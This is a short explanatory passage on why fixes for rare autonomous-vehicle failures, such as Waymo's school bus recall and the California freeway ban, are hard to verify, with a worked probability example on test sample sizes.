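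Waymo's school bus recall shows why an operator should keep checking after a fix. In September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this through its own monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and updated the software that November. But Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

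Fixes for rare failures are hard to verify. Suppose cars enter a closed lane at one in every 1,000 construction zones. Even if an update changed nothing, they would have a 37% chance of passing the next 1,000 zones without an error. It takes about 3,000 zones to reduce that chance to 5%.

The 3,000 zones must also differ from one another, because such failures seem to cluster. On 18 May, for example, seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake. The California ban will stay in force until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban covers testing as well as ordinary service, so Waymo will have to gather its evidence in simulation, on closed tracks or in other states, then show that the evidence applies to California's freeways.
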